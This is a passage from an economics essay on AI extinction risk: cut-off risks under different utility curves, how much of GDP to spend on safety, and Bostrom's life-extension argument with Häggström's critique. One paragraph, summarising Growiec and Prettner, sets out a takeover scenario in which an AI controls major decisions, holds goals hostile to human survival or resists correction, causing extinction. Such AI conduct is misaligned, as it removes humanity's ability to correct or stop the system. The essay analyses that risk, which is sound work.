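| Experts, mean; life satisfaction | 1.3 | 15% | 27% |
| Income tax; pooled UK estimate | 1.5 | 10% | 17% |
| Saving | 1.6 | 9% | 14% |
| Insurance | 2.2 | 4% | 6% |

The model breaks down at Chetty's lower average of 0.71, because utility would then grow by 2.9 percent a year under AI, faster than the 2 percent at which the planner discounts it. The future would have infinite value even without a singularity, and the planner would accept any risk short of certainty.

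The median estimates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5 and 10 percent, fall within the range where the cut-offs lie, between 4 and 15 percent. Both estimates are below the cut-off if γ = 1.5, though 10 percent only just, and both are above it if γ = 2, though 5 percent only just. Ordinary disagreement about γ is therefore enough to reverse the decision for risks of this size. That disagreement matters less if the risk is nearer the AI Futures Project's illustrative 40 percent, which is above the cut-off for 10 percent growth whenever γ is at least 1.

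### One number for three attitudes

The estimates differ partly because γ measures three things: how much people dislike risk, how much they dislike having plenty in some years and little in others, and how much more weight a society gives to the poor than to the rich. The standard model uses the same curve for all three, but there is no psychological reason why a person who buys a lot of insurance should also favour steeply progressive taxes.

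Groom and Maddison could not reject the hypothesis that their estimates from these different areas of life all reflect a single number, though the result was close (p = 0.076). A 2009 survey by Atkinson and colleagues, which Groom and Maddison cite, suggests instead that the values differ. The median answers implied a γ of 3 to 5 for risk, 2 to 3 for inequality and 8.8 for differences over time, and Atkinson and colleagues called the three attitudes "siblings, not triplets". The respondents were not a representative sample, and people answering hypothetical questions may not give much thought to the numbers. But the choice of γ has large effects. With γ at 8.8, even infinite consumption would not justify an extinction risk above 0.24 percent in Jones's second model.

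Growiec and Prettner (2025) use the same family of utility functions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They warn that the function makes people's willingness to shift consumption between years also determine humanity's willingness to risk extinction. They call this uncharted territory and advise caution about their own results.

Adopting AI is a gamble, but nearly all the evidence on attitudes to risk comes from gambles that people survive, with modest sums at stake. Measured risk aversion can depend on the size of the stakes. *Consumption Commitments, Unemployment Durations, and Local Risk Aversion*, an NBER working paper, studies people with commitments such as a house, which they cannot adjust without selling. A moderate loss hurts them badly because they have to make all the cuts elsewhere. If the change is large enough, they move and adjust all their spending. The paper estimates that γ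 is about ten times as large for moderate changes in income as for large ones. If so, insurance data exaggerate how quickly extra consumption loses its value over the enormous range that matters for AI, and the true cut-offs are higher than the insurance row suggests.

Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, objects more fundamentally that choices between gambles show which gambles people prefer, but not how much better off a preferred outcome makes them. Suppose a person always chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility. We could stretch the scale of those expected utilities, widening the gaps near the top, and the ranking of the gambles and the person's choices would stay the same. Hammitt finds a similar problem with the evidence from saving. Taxes have a different problem, since they may reflect a government's special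 concern for the worst-off as well as how much money benefits them.

Some philosophers, including John Broome and Matthew Adler, assume that people are neutral towards risks to their own wellbeing. On that assumption, people turn down fair bets on money only because each extra unit of money adds less to their wellbeing than the one before. The assumption is reasonable, but observing people's behaviour cannot confirm it.

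How much Hammitt's objection weakens the AI models depends on the planner's task. If the planner should take only the gambles that people would take for themselves, choices under risk are the right kind of evidence, and the objection matters little. But Jones's planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive, now and later. That sum depends on how much each gain adds to welfare, which someone has to judge.

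### Goods that do not exist yet

Every estimate of γ comes from people choosing among the goods of their own time. The economist Philip Trammell thinks this is why the models imply a ceiling on utility. In a talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, he imagines the Golden Horde, a successor state of Genghis Khan's empire, with horses as its only consumer good. Its economists would notice that each additional horse adds less utility than the one before, and they would probably conclude that utility levels off as wealth increases. They would be wrong about wealth because they could not account for new goods such as antibiotics or recorded music.

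In a 2023 paper (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods*, 2023), Trammell argues that standard growth models leave out new products and so understate the benefits of growth by an arbitrary amount. He also argues that they exaggerate how far richer people will turn from consumption to other things, such as safety. The value of extra spending may fall quickly within any one year and then recover as new things to buy appear. This might help explain why estimates of γ are higher when based on insurance than on hours of work, since some of Chetty's evidence covers a century in which the range of goods changed greatly.

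The consumption figure on the horizontal axis is also problematic. Statisticians measure growth in real consumption by averaging the growth of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Trammell points out that the resulting series is well behaved only if everyone has the same tastes and, at given prices, rich and poor divide their spending in the same proportions. A good that nobody has invented yet has no share of spending. "Fifty-five times today's consumption" is therefore much vaguer than it looks in the formula.

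Historical income growth gives some support to these doubts. If consumption per person has grown about as much as US income since 1870, Americans then consumed one-eighteenth as much as Americans do today. With γ = 2, a year of their lives would score 7 − 18 = −11, far worse than death. Even with γ = 1.5, the score is slightly negative, at about −0.5. With logarithmic utility, it is 3.1. People in 1870 preferred living to dying, so the curve that Jones finds most sensible for the next century fits the past badly. A defender could reply that γ may be lower for poor people than for rich ones, and that only the part of the curve above today's consumption matters for AI. But nobody has observed that part, and if γ can vary with income, there is no reason to expect it to stay at 2 for people far richer than anyone today.

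The cut-off depends heavily on the height of the ceiling. If new goods that only AI could deliver raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, with everything else in the γ = 2 case unchanged, the cut-off for infinite consumption would rise from 7.1 to 19 percent. Ordinary growth might eventually bring the same goods without the danger. But if that took a century, the cut-off would still be 17 percent, because discounting at 2 percent a year would greatly reduce the value of goods that arrived so late.

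The objection means that a cut-off of 2 or 5 percent depends on a guess about how good life could become, and wages, taxes and insurance policies provide almost no information about that. It does not make the one-in-three gamble acceptable, however. A ceiling of 8 still rules out most of the risk that would be acceptable under logarithmic utility, and under Jones's first model a hazard of 2 percent a year is too high at any γ.

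## What share of income is worth spending to lower the risk

In the previous section's models, the danger is fixed and the question is whether growth justifies it. In a 2025 paper, Jones instead assumes that AI will arrive in any case and asks how much income people should give up beforehand to make it safer. This is closer to the decision about a pause, since a pause is also a sacrifice made to lower a risk.

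### Effectiveness, risk and the value of life

In Jones's model, people live through a first period of about ten years and then face extinction once, with probability δ. If they survive, they enjoy the rest of their lives. During the first period they can give up a share x of their income to lower δ. They should keep adding to x until the last dollar costs as much utility as the extra safety is worth. That condition can be written as a product of three factors:

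x/(1 − x) = η × δ × V/(u′(c)c).

The left side is spending relative to consumption. The first factor on the right, η, is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the size of the risk, and the third is the value of people's remaining lives measured in years of consumption, which is about 180 at a VSL of $10 million.

Jones makes a rough estimate by assuming a risk of 1 percent and an η of 0.01, which means that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. The share of GDP worth spending is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 percent. He regards all three numbers as cautious. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York restates the condition in dollars, saying that each person should pay η times $100,000.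 He puts question marks next to the 0.01. Wage studies give some support for the $100,000, but there is no comparable evidence for η.

### What the full model recommends

Effectiveness changes as spending rises, so Jones assumes a curve for it. Some of the risk is beyond anyone's control, and each extra year's worth of GDP removes the same proportion of the rest:

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(Tx)].

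Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share that money can remove, and ξ is the part of that share that a full year's GDP would eliminate. Spending a share x for T years uses up Tx years of GDP. The baseline values are:

- an extinction risk of 1 percent, of which half is removable
- a year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which takes the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent
- ten years to prepare
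- γ = 2, with welfare discounted at 1 percent a year
- a VSL of $10 million and no weight on future generations.

Jones finds that people should then spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how this share changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
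| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Twenty years to prepare | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Modest concern for future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The last row adds as many future people as are alive today, with each of their lives worth twice the remaining life of an average American.

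Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for inputs such as the risk, from 0 to 2 percent, and the share of it that could be removed, from none to all. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in a third. With risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of runs with no recommended spending fell to 13 percent.

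Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar is a bad buy, because later dollars remove less risk and cost more utility. The first dollar lowers the risk at a rate that follows from the slope of the curve at x = 0, so the condition for spending nothing is

−ln(1 − ξ) × T × φδ₀ × L < 1,

where L is the value of life at the end of the period, seen from today. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left in ten years' time, which lowers 180 to 135, and discounting lowers it further to 122. In the baseline, the left side is 0.69 × 10 × 0.5% × 122, or about 4.2. (Jones's rounded version gives 3.) By this test people should spend nothing if the initial risk is below 0.24 percent, or if less than 12 percent of a 1 percent risk is removable.

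### Ten years of spending at the cost of one

These shares are too high because the model understates the cost of the spending. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. If removing the whole 1 percent is worth $100,000 a person, that reduction is worth $25,000, but it costs a year's income, which is $56,000 in the model. The model's optimal spending over the decade is even higher, at 1.58 years' income, or about $88,000 a person, for a reduction worth roughly $33,000.

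The error is in the units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it counts the whole ten-year sacrifice as if it lasted one year. Counting all ten years removes the T from the condition for spending nothing, and the left side falls from 4.2 to 0.42. People who care only about themselves should then spend nothing in the baseline case. (The correction and the figures that follow from it are calculations from Jones's equations and do not appear in his paper.)

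With a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The right share to spend is therefore 15.8 percent for an initial risk of 10 percent, and 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent. If the risk is below about 2.4 percent, people should spend nothing unless they also care about future generations. With the modest concern for future people that Jones assumes, a 1 percent risk justifies spending about 5 percent of GDP a year. The rough calculation needs the same correction, because its 1.8 percent is a share of one year's income to cover the whole decade, which is about $1,000 a person, or $100 a year.

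The paper's main conclusion is that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is usually worthwhile. With these assumptions about effectiveness, that holds for a risk of 5 or 10 percent, the median answers AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey, but not for a risk of 1 percent.

In slides from August 2025, Jones makes a smaller claim, that it is easy to justify spending $100 billion, or a third of 1 percent of GDP. This is easier to defend than the larger shares. It comes to about $300 per American, which is worth paying if it lowers a 1 percent risk to 0.997 percent. On Jones's curve, $100 billion would reduce the risk by less than that, but only because the curve makes the first $100 billion hardly more productive than the next. Each halving of the removable risk costs a year's GDP. Research rarely works like that, least of all in a neglected field, where the easiest problems are still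 unsolved. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

### Covid-19 as a yardstick

Jones also argues for spending large sums by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. If losing 4 percent of GDP was a sensible response to a death rate of 0.3 percent, he suggests, a similar response to a larger risk from AI should be sensible too.

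Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, calculated a much larger sacrifice by multiplying the death rate by v and by the years of life each victim lost. Victims lost about 14.5 years on average, so with v = 6 and a death rate of 0.44 percent, the product is 38 percent of one year's consumption. The figure falls to 28 percent after allowing for each further cut in consumption hurting more than the last (γ = 2). With the same allowance, it is 41 percent at a death rate of 0.81 percent, an early estimate from Imperial College London.

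By the same method, avoiding the 0.3 percent death rate would be worth 21 percent of a year's consumption, about five times what the country lost. An AI catastrophe would also kill young people, and with 40 years of life at stake instead of 14.5, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk would be worth 42 percent of a year's consumption.

But the pandemic is a poor guide to how much a country will pay for safety from AI. The 0.3 percent is close to the share of Americans who died despite the sacrifice. The comparison leaves out the number of deaths the sacrifice averted, which is needed to judge whether the 4 percent was worth spending.

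Most of the sacrifice during the COVID-19 pandemic was also voluntary. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson found that consumer traffic fell by 60 percentage points, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. People began avoiding shops before the orders came, and avoided them more where more people were dying. Staying home immediately lowered a person's own risk. Individuals can't lower their own extinction risk from AI this way, because safety work that lowers the risk lowers it for everyone.

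In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) proposes asteroid defence as a better comparison. A large asteroid could also kill everyone, and a country that deflects one protects its rivals as well. She estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion, on a generous count, and has cut the chance of a strike that would destroy the country by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. Across 340 million people, that averts about 4,000 expected deaths at roughly $0.75 million each, compared with the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones.

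Her figure rests on a guess that the programme halved the risk, and it counts only ten years of a benefit she thinks is permanent. Counting more years would lower the price per life further. The low spending does not show that Americans put little value on survival, since only 9 percent of adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA should do no work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that the public may be unable to judge very small probabilities, and so puts little pressure on politicians to spend more. That would be an even greater problem with AI, because experts disagree about the probability itself.

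She also worries that countries will leave the spending to others. This affects what governments will do more than what the safety is worth. Jones counts only American lives as the benefit of American spending, so if the spending is worthwhile for the United States alone, it is still worthwhile when other countries pay nothing.

### The price of removing the danger altogether

*The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much a planner would give up to eliminate the danger, leaving aside what the money could achieve. Growiec and Prettner's scenarios branch at four points. First, AI that can do all economically valuable work either arrives or does not. If it arrives, it may take over the main decisions, which they consider necessary for explosive growth because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. An AI in charge may have goals incompatible with human survival, causing immediate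 extinction. Even if its goals are right at first, it may resist correction when circumstances change, causing extinction later. With a 50 percent chance at every branch, the total probability of doom is 19 percent, with 12.5 percent from immediate extinction and about 6 percent from later extinction.

The planner then compares a risky takeover with one that is certain to go well but requires giving up a share of consumption in every year from the takeover onwards. The table shows the share the planner would give up to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, assuming logarithmic utility.

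| Growth after takeover | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 79% | 71% | 69% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 87% | 76% | 72% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 95% | 82% | 77% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 98% | 87% | 81% |
| 40% | over 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 85% |

Faster growth raises the price because there is more to lose, and impatience lowers it because most of the gains come later. The whole table follows from one formula, derived here from the paper's equations:

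x = 1 − e^(−δ(v + g/ρ)).

Only the ratio of growth to time preference (ρ) matters, so 10 percent growth with ρ at 1 percent gives the same 87 percent as 30 percent growth with ρ at 3 percent. Time preference matters far more when the danger is in the future. With 30 percent growth, the planner would give up 92 percent of consumption to avoid certain extinction a century after the takeover if ρ is 3 percent, but only 27 percent if ρ is 5 percent.

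These shares can't be used to set a safety budget, because people would pay them out of future wealth. With growth at 30 percent, people who gave up 87 percent of their consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years. Safety research has to happen before the takeover, when nobody has that wealth yet. The shares show how bad the risk is, but Jones's question of how much people should pay now remains open.

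The paper also does not tie its value of life to observed behaviour. Its tables imply that people start with about 47,000 times the consumption at which life would be no better than death. For an American, that means life is worth living on anything above about a dollar a year. With logarithmic utility, v comes out at 10.8, and returning it to 6 lowers the 87 percent only modestly, to 80 percent.

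With γ = 1.5, the value Growiec and Prettner prefer, v is about 430, or a VSL of roughly $700 million. This is why their planner, with 30 percent growth and ρ at 3 percent, accepts a takeover only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. With v at 6 and everything else unchanged, the cut-off rises to about 16 percent. Their claim that a realistic planner would tolerate almost no risk therefore depends on a value of life about seventy times the one people reveal through their choices.

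The paper also reports that the planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption even under AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimate. But that figure is based on a risk of about 2 percent, given that a takeover has already happened. LeCun's own estimate is below 0.01 percent, which the paper's illustration reaches by assuming that a takeover is very unlikely. For a risk of 0.01 percent, the planner would pay about 0.2 percent of consumption when growth is 30 percent and ρ is 3 percent.

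A danger that nobody can remove weakens the case for paying to remove others. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the threat of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in avoiding it. A constant yearly hazard has the same effect as a higher ρ. If other dangers added 2 percent a year to a ρ of 1 percent, the planner's price in the table would fall from 87 to 76 percent at 10 percent growth. This effect is limited, and it need not apply to a danger that spending can reduce. In Jones's model, a larger initial risk from AI always calls for more spending.

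### When the spending is forgone growth

In Jones's model, people pay for safety out of income that doesn't depend on their choices, whereas the cost of a pause is lost growth. The condition for the best sacrifice has the same form, but effectiveness now means the fall in extinction risk per unit of output lost. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, losing 1 percent of one year's consumption, or $560 per person, is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.0056 percentage points, about 1 in 18,000.

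A pause may cost more than that because it can depress incomes for many years. But the people who lose the money would have been richer than people are today. With γ = 2, a dollar lost by someone twice as rich counts a quarter as much, so a pause reduces welfare less than a tax that raises the same amount now.

In practice, spending on safety is hard to separate from slowing AI down. Lashkari points out that most of the leading proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast AI develops, and Jones's slides list both slowing down and safety research among the possible measures. A company that moves computing power into safety research has less left for other work.

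*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the choice of where to get computing power for safety research. If it comes from customers, they get less service, but AI advances on schedule. If it comes from research on stronger models, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability arrives, but people also spend longer exposed to the dangers of the current one. Delay therefore lowers the overall risk only if the extra research time reduces it by more than the longer exposure adds.

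In Gan's main case, customers give up about two months' worth of the services they would otherwise receive during the dangerous period. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is smaller. Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1 percent of US GDP. If the services were worth that much, customers would be giving up less than 0.2 percent of a year's GDP to remove about a third of the risk. In Jones's baseline, spending a whole year's GDP removes a quarter of the risk. On that assumption, safety work is hundreds of times as effective per dollar in Gan's model as in Jones's.

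Both figures rest on assumptions rather than measurements. Gan's reductions follow from a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's illustrative numbers, and Jones chose his curve to cover a wide range of possibilities. No one has estimated how far the extinction risk falls for each unit of output lost to a pause. The halts at OpenAI and the delay at Anthropic in 2026 were too short and too recent to estimate this from, and their main purpose was to contain or secure particular models. Disagreement about the VSL changes the answer by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with a gap of several hundred times. Because the factors multiply, a pause that makes nothing safer justifies no sacrifice, however much people value their lives.

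## When AI would also make people live longer

In the calculations so far, the main reward for accepting a risk of extinction has been higher consumption. If γ is 2 or more, that reward is small, because a year of an American's life already scores at least 6 out of a possible 7. But AI might also help people live longer. Someone who lives twice as long has twice as many years worth about 6 each, and the cap on the value of one year doesn't limit the number of years. Jones points out that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk, so a planner can weigh years gained against years risked without first working out what extra consumption is worth to the rich.

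### Halving the death rate

If m is the ordinary yearly death rate and h is the yearly extinction hazard, a person survives T years with probability e^(−(h+m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two rates. An AI that raised the yearly extinction hazard by half a percentage point and lowered the ordinary death rate by the same amount would leave everyone's chance of survival unchanged.

Jones applies this to the one-time gamble in his second model. Without AI, 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, the death rate falls to 0.5 percent and life expectancy doubles to 200 years. The table shows how much extinction risk the planner would accept. The first and last columns of cut-offs are Jones's, and the middle one follows from his formula if growth stays at 2 percent.

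| γ | δ* with 10% growth only | δ* with longer life only | δ* with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, longer life alone justifies about five times as much risk as fast growth alone. The effective discount rate includes the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. An endless run of equally good years then counts as 67 years instead of 50, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 25 percent (1 − 50/67) to get it. This limit doesn't depend on the curvature of utility, γ, which is why the cut-offs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are so close.

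A far smaller medical gain could change the decision. With γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, a 10 percent risk of extinction becomes acceptable if AI lowers the death rate from 1 percent to about 0.89 percent.

Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths also make the population grow faster forever. The extra people do not produce the result, since a planner who counts only people now alive, and whose ρ is 1 percent, gets exactly the same cut-offs.

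### Forty years against 1,400

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves consumption out and counts years of life. He takes the person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who already exist count. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, unless the launch kills them all at once. Launching raises their life expectancy if (1 − δ) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the cut-off is

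δ* = 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

The 40 years is world life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. The 1,400 years comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year. If medicine could keep everyone's annual death rate at 0.07 percent permanently, people would live 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. Bostrom calls this conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people now.

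The exact figure matters much less than whether AI stops ageing. Even 400 years would give a cut-off of 90 percent, but if AI added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

Bostrom also allows for life after AI to be better, not just longer. If each year were twice as good, the cut-off for the 20-year gain would rise from 33 to 67 percent. But that doubling does not fit Jones's more cautious utility functions. With γ = 2, the value of a year can rise only from 6 to 7, which would raise the cut-off to 43 percent.

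Jones's cut-offs are lower than 97 percent partly because he assumes a smaller medical advance. Even if AI lowered the death rate in his model to 1 in 1,400, the cut-off for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth would be only about 50 percent. Most of the remaining gap comes from discounting, which Bostrom leaves out of this first model and adds later.

Bostrom objects to comparing AI with Russian roulette because a player who declines that game is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day. He prefers to compare developing AI with having a dangerous heart bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will certainly do so later.

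He is right that forgoing AI would not make people safe. But his patient would otherwise live for only several more months, while the average person in his model has 40 years left. Most healthy 30-year-olds would refuse an operation with a 97 percent chance of killing them, whatever it promised the survivors. Either they are mistaken about their own interests, or 1,400 years of life is not worth 35 times as much to them as 40.

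### What the later centuries are worth

Bostrom takes up the second possibility in a later version of his model. Most people would rather add ten years to a life that would otherwise last 30 more than to one that would last 1,390 more. He therefore lets the value of a remaining lifespan of L years rise in proportion to L^(1−κ), where κ measures how fast extra years lose their value. (Bostrom writes γ for this too, but it is separate from curvature over consumption.) In the undiscounted comparison with 40 years, the cut-off becomes

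δ* = 1 − (40/L)^(1−κ).

His main value for κ is 0.26. The table applies the formula to that value and to a much higher one, 0.9.

| Life expectancy if AI goes well | κ = 0 | κ = 0.26 | κ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 26% | 4% |
| 80 years | 50% | 40% | 7% |
| 200 years | 80% | 70% | 15% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 93% | 30% |

The second row is the easiest to judge. Someone with κ = 0.26 would accept a 40 percent chance of dying today in exchange for 80 more years instead of 40. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death. If few would accept a 40 percent chance of death either, then 0.26 is too low. With κ = 0.9, a person would accept at most a 7 percent chance for the same doubling, which seems closer to how people behave, though that is only a guess.

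The answer to that question determines everything in the bottom row. It takes just over five doublings to get from 40 years to 1,400, and with this type of curve, a person tolerates the same risk for each doubling. Someone who would accept at most a 1 percent risk to double a 40-year lifespan would accept a risk of only 5 percent to live 1,400 years.

Bostrom takes 0.26 from health economics, where most estimates of κ lie between 0.15 and 0.35. One of the two studies he cites is *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, in which Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues surveyed the general population of Spain. They asked 977 people to imagine ten years in a given state of poor health, followed by death, and to say how many healthy years would be just as good. Another 300 people compared health histories that differed only in the first year, with nine healthy years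 after it. The curve that best predicted the second group's answers from the first group's had a κ of 0.35, somewhat higher than in earlier studies. In *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, the choices of 5,367 people in an online survey also support a curve of this type.

These studies help health services compare treatments, but they are a poor basis for valuing centuries of life. Extending the Spanish curve from ten years to 1,400 is a 140-fold extrapolation. Nobody in either Spanish survey faced a risk of death, so the answers don't show how much people dislike gambling with their lives. The answers also can't separate the falling value of extra years from impatience. Bostrom may therefore be counting impatience twice, because the version of his model that uses 0.26 also discounts future years.

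The choice of curve matters as much as κ. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve, which has a ceiling. If its estimated rate of 0.48 is yearly, the value of 40 years is already so close to the ceiling that the prospect of 1,400 years would justify practically no risk. The exponential curve predicted people's answers much less well, but the surveys behind both curves cannot be used to determine how people value years beyond an ordinary lifespan.

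Some people hold that a life is largely complete at about 70 and that further years add little. Bostrom thinks this confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it, which is plausible if medicine can restore youth. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients still valued their time highly, but wanting another year at 85 is weak evidence about the value of a ninth century of life.

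### Whether AI would deliver the medicine

The 97 percent figure assumes that a successful launch is certain to bring the medicine and that nothing else ever will. DaystarEld, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects to the second assumption. Bostrom works through eight scenarios for safety research, but he never estimates how likely people are to live much longer without superintelligence.

A small extension of his model puts a number on the objection. Let q be the chance that a successful launch leads to 1,400-year lives, and p the chance that ordinary research or narrower AI does so anyway. In all other cases people have their usual 40 years. With κ = 0, the cut-off is

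δ* = 1 − (40 + 1,360p)/(40 + 1,360q).

| Chance without superintelligence, p | q = 100% | q = 50% | q = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| 10% | 87% | 76% | 54% |
| 25% | 73% | 47% | 0% |

Doubt about whether superintelligence would lengthen lives barely changes the result on its own, because even a 25 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth far more than 40 years. The result changes a great deal if there is also a fair chance of getting the same medicine another way. If both routes are equally likely to work, longer life gives no reason to take any extra risk. The calculation ignores timing, which favours superintelligence if the other route is slower and many people would die before it succeeded.

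Bostrom partly concedes the point. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. Most people now alive could expect to live that long, and researchers would have had time to reduce the danger. He thinks such breakthroughs are more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. He also models a case where death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 as soon as superintelligence is ready but before anyone launches it. The best pause gets longer, but not dramatically longer unless people discount the future very little. DaystarEld's complaint still applies, because Bostrom calculates what such a breakthrough would change without estimating how likely it is.

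A decision to pause involves a narrower comparison than the one in the table. A pause in frontier development need not stop medical research or its use of existing AI, so it delays only the treatments that need more capable AI.

Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would save many lives quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Yet he assumes that death rates fall the moment a superintelligence launches, even though it would also have to test its treatments on people. A lag between launch and treatment makes little difference to his simple choice between launching now and never. If treatments arrived 20 years after the launch and people kept dying at today's rate until then, the cut-off would still be 95 percent. The lag makes more difference to a pause, because people who would die before the trials finished lose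 nothing if the launch comes later.

The cures that Amodei forecasts would also fall far short of ending ageing. People cured of cancer and heart disease would still grow old, so the case where AI adds 20 years fits his forecast better. In that case, the cut-off is at most 33 percent, and it is 4 percent if κ is 0.9. Ordinary research could also more easily add 20 years than end ageing, and any part of that gain that arrived during a pause would lower the cut-off further.

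### A lottery with the same score

In a footnote, Bostrom says that δ can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. This makes his model equally favourable to a very different plan, in which 97 percent of people, chosen at random, are certain to die so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Everyone's life expectancy before the draw is 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. Hardly anyone would accept a plan in which 7.76 billion of eight billion people die.

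Yet the lottery is better than the gamble in one way, because it leaves 240 million survivors who can have children and carry on what others began. Anyone who cares even slightly about this should prefer the lottery to a 97 percent chance that nobody is left. If the lottery is monstrous, it is hard to see how the gamble can be acceptable. The problem remains at lower cut-offs, since a 30 percent risk of extinction has the same score as the certain death of 2.4 billion people.

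Bostrom claims less than this criticism assumes, which partly answers it. He shows that a launch would raise life expectancy under certain assumptions, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A defender could add that the lottery involves deliberately killing people, while a launch only exposes them to danger. That difference matters morally but does not affect life expectancy, so anyone who relies on it has accepted that life expectancy cannot settle the question.

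Another, less convincing defense is that the gamble is fairer because everyone shares the same fate, whereas the lottery gives a few people an enormous prize and kills the rest. But in 97 cases out of 100, the gamble makes everyone's fate equal only by also killing the 3 percent who would have survived the lottery.

Jones's cut-offs are open to the same objection, because his planner also considers only each person's risk of death. He acknowledges that treating extinction as worse than the sum of the individual deaths could lower the cut-offs.

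### Consent and people not yet born

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper on other grounds. He thinks most people's real preferences look nothing like the ones in the model. If ordinary people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would reject even 1 percent and question the sanity of whoever was asking. He cites no survey, and answers to such a strange question might not be stable. But if he is right, κ is very close to 1 and the health studies are of no use here.

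Bostrom's paper contains a possible reply, that what people say they want can differ from what is good for them. They may misjudge the danger, or how good life after AI would be. Häggström calls this reasoning paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he objects to using it to justify a gamble with everyone's life.

Häggström also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. A heart patient chooses the operation and bears the risk, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for eight billion people. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a reasonable condition for a launch, but a long pause also raises a problem of consent, because some people who are ill now would die waiting for a cure, and they may not have agreed to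 wait.

Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom does consider that old people care about their grandchildren, who can wait longer. He thinks this roughly cancels out, because the young care about their parents and grandparents too. But these relatives are all alive today, and Häggström also cares about future generations. Bostrom's calculation leaves out that concern, even though it is a preference of someone who already exists.

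Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves future generations for later work. Häggström objects that policymakers may act on this incomplete analysis. Including future generations could well support the opposite conclusion. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction.

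## Discounting future consumption when growth may become explosive

A pause would leave people with less money and fewer treatments in some years and might save lives in others. To add these effects up, economists have to decide what a gain ten years from now is worth today. The present value of future money depends on how rich people will be by then, and a switch from ordinary to explosive growth changes that value by a factor of about 270.

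### The Ramsey rule

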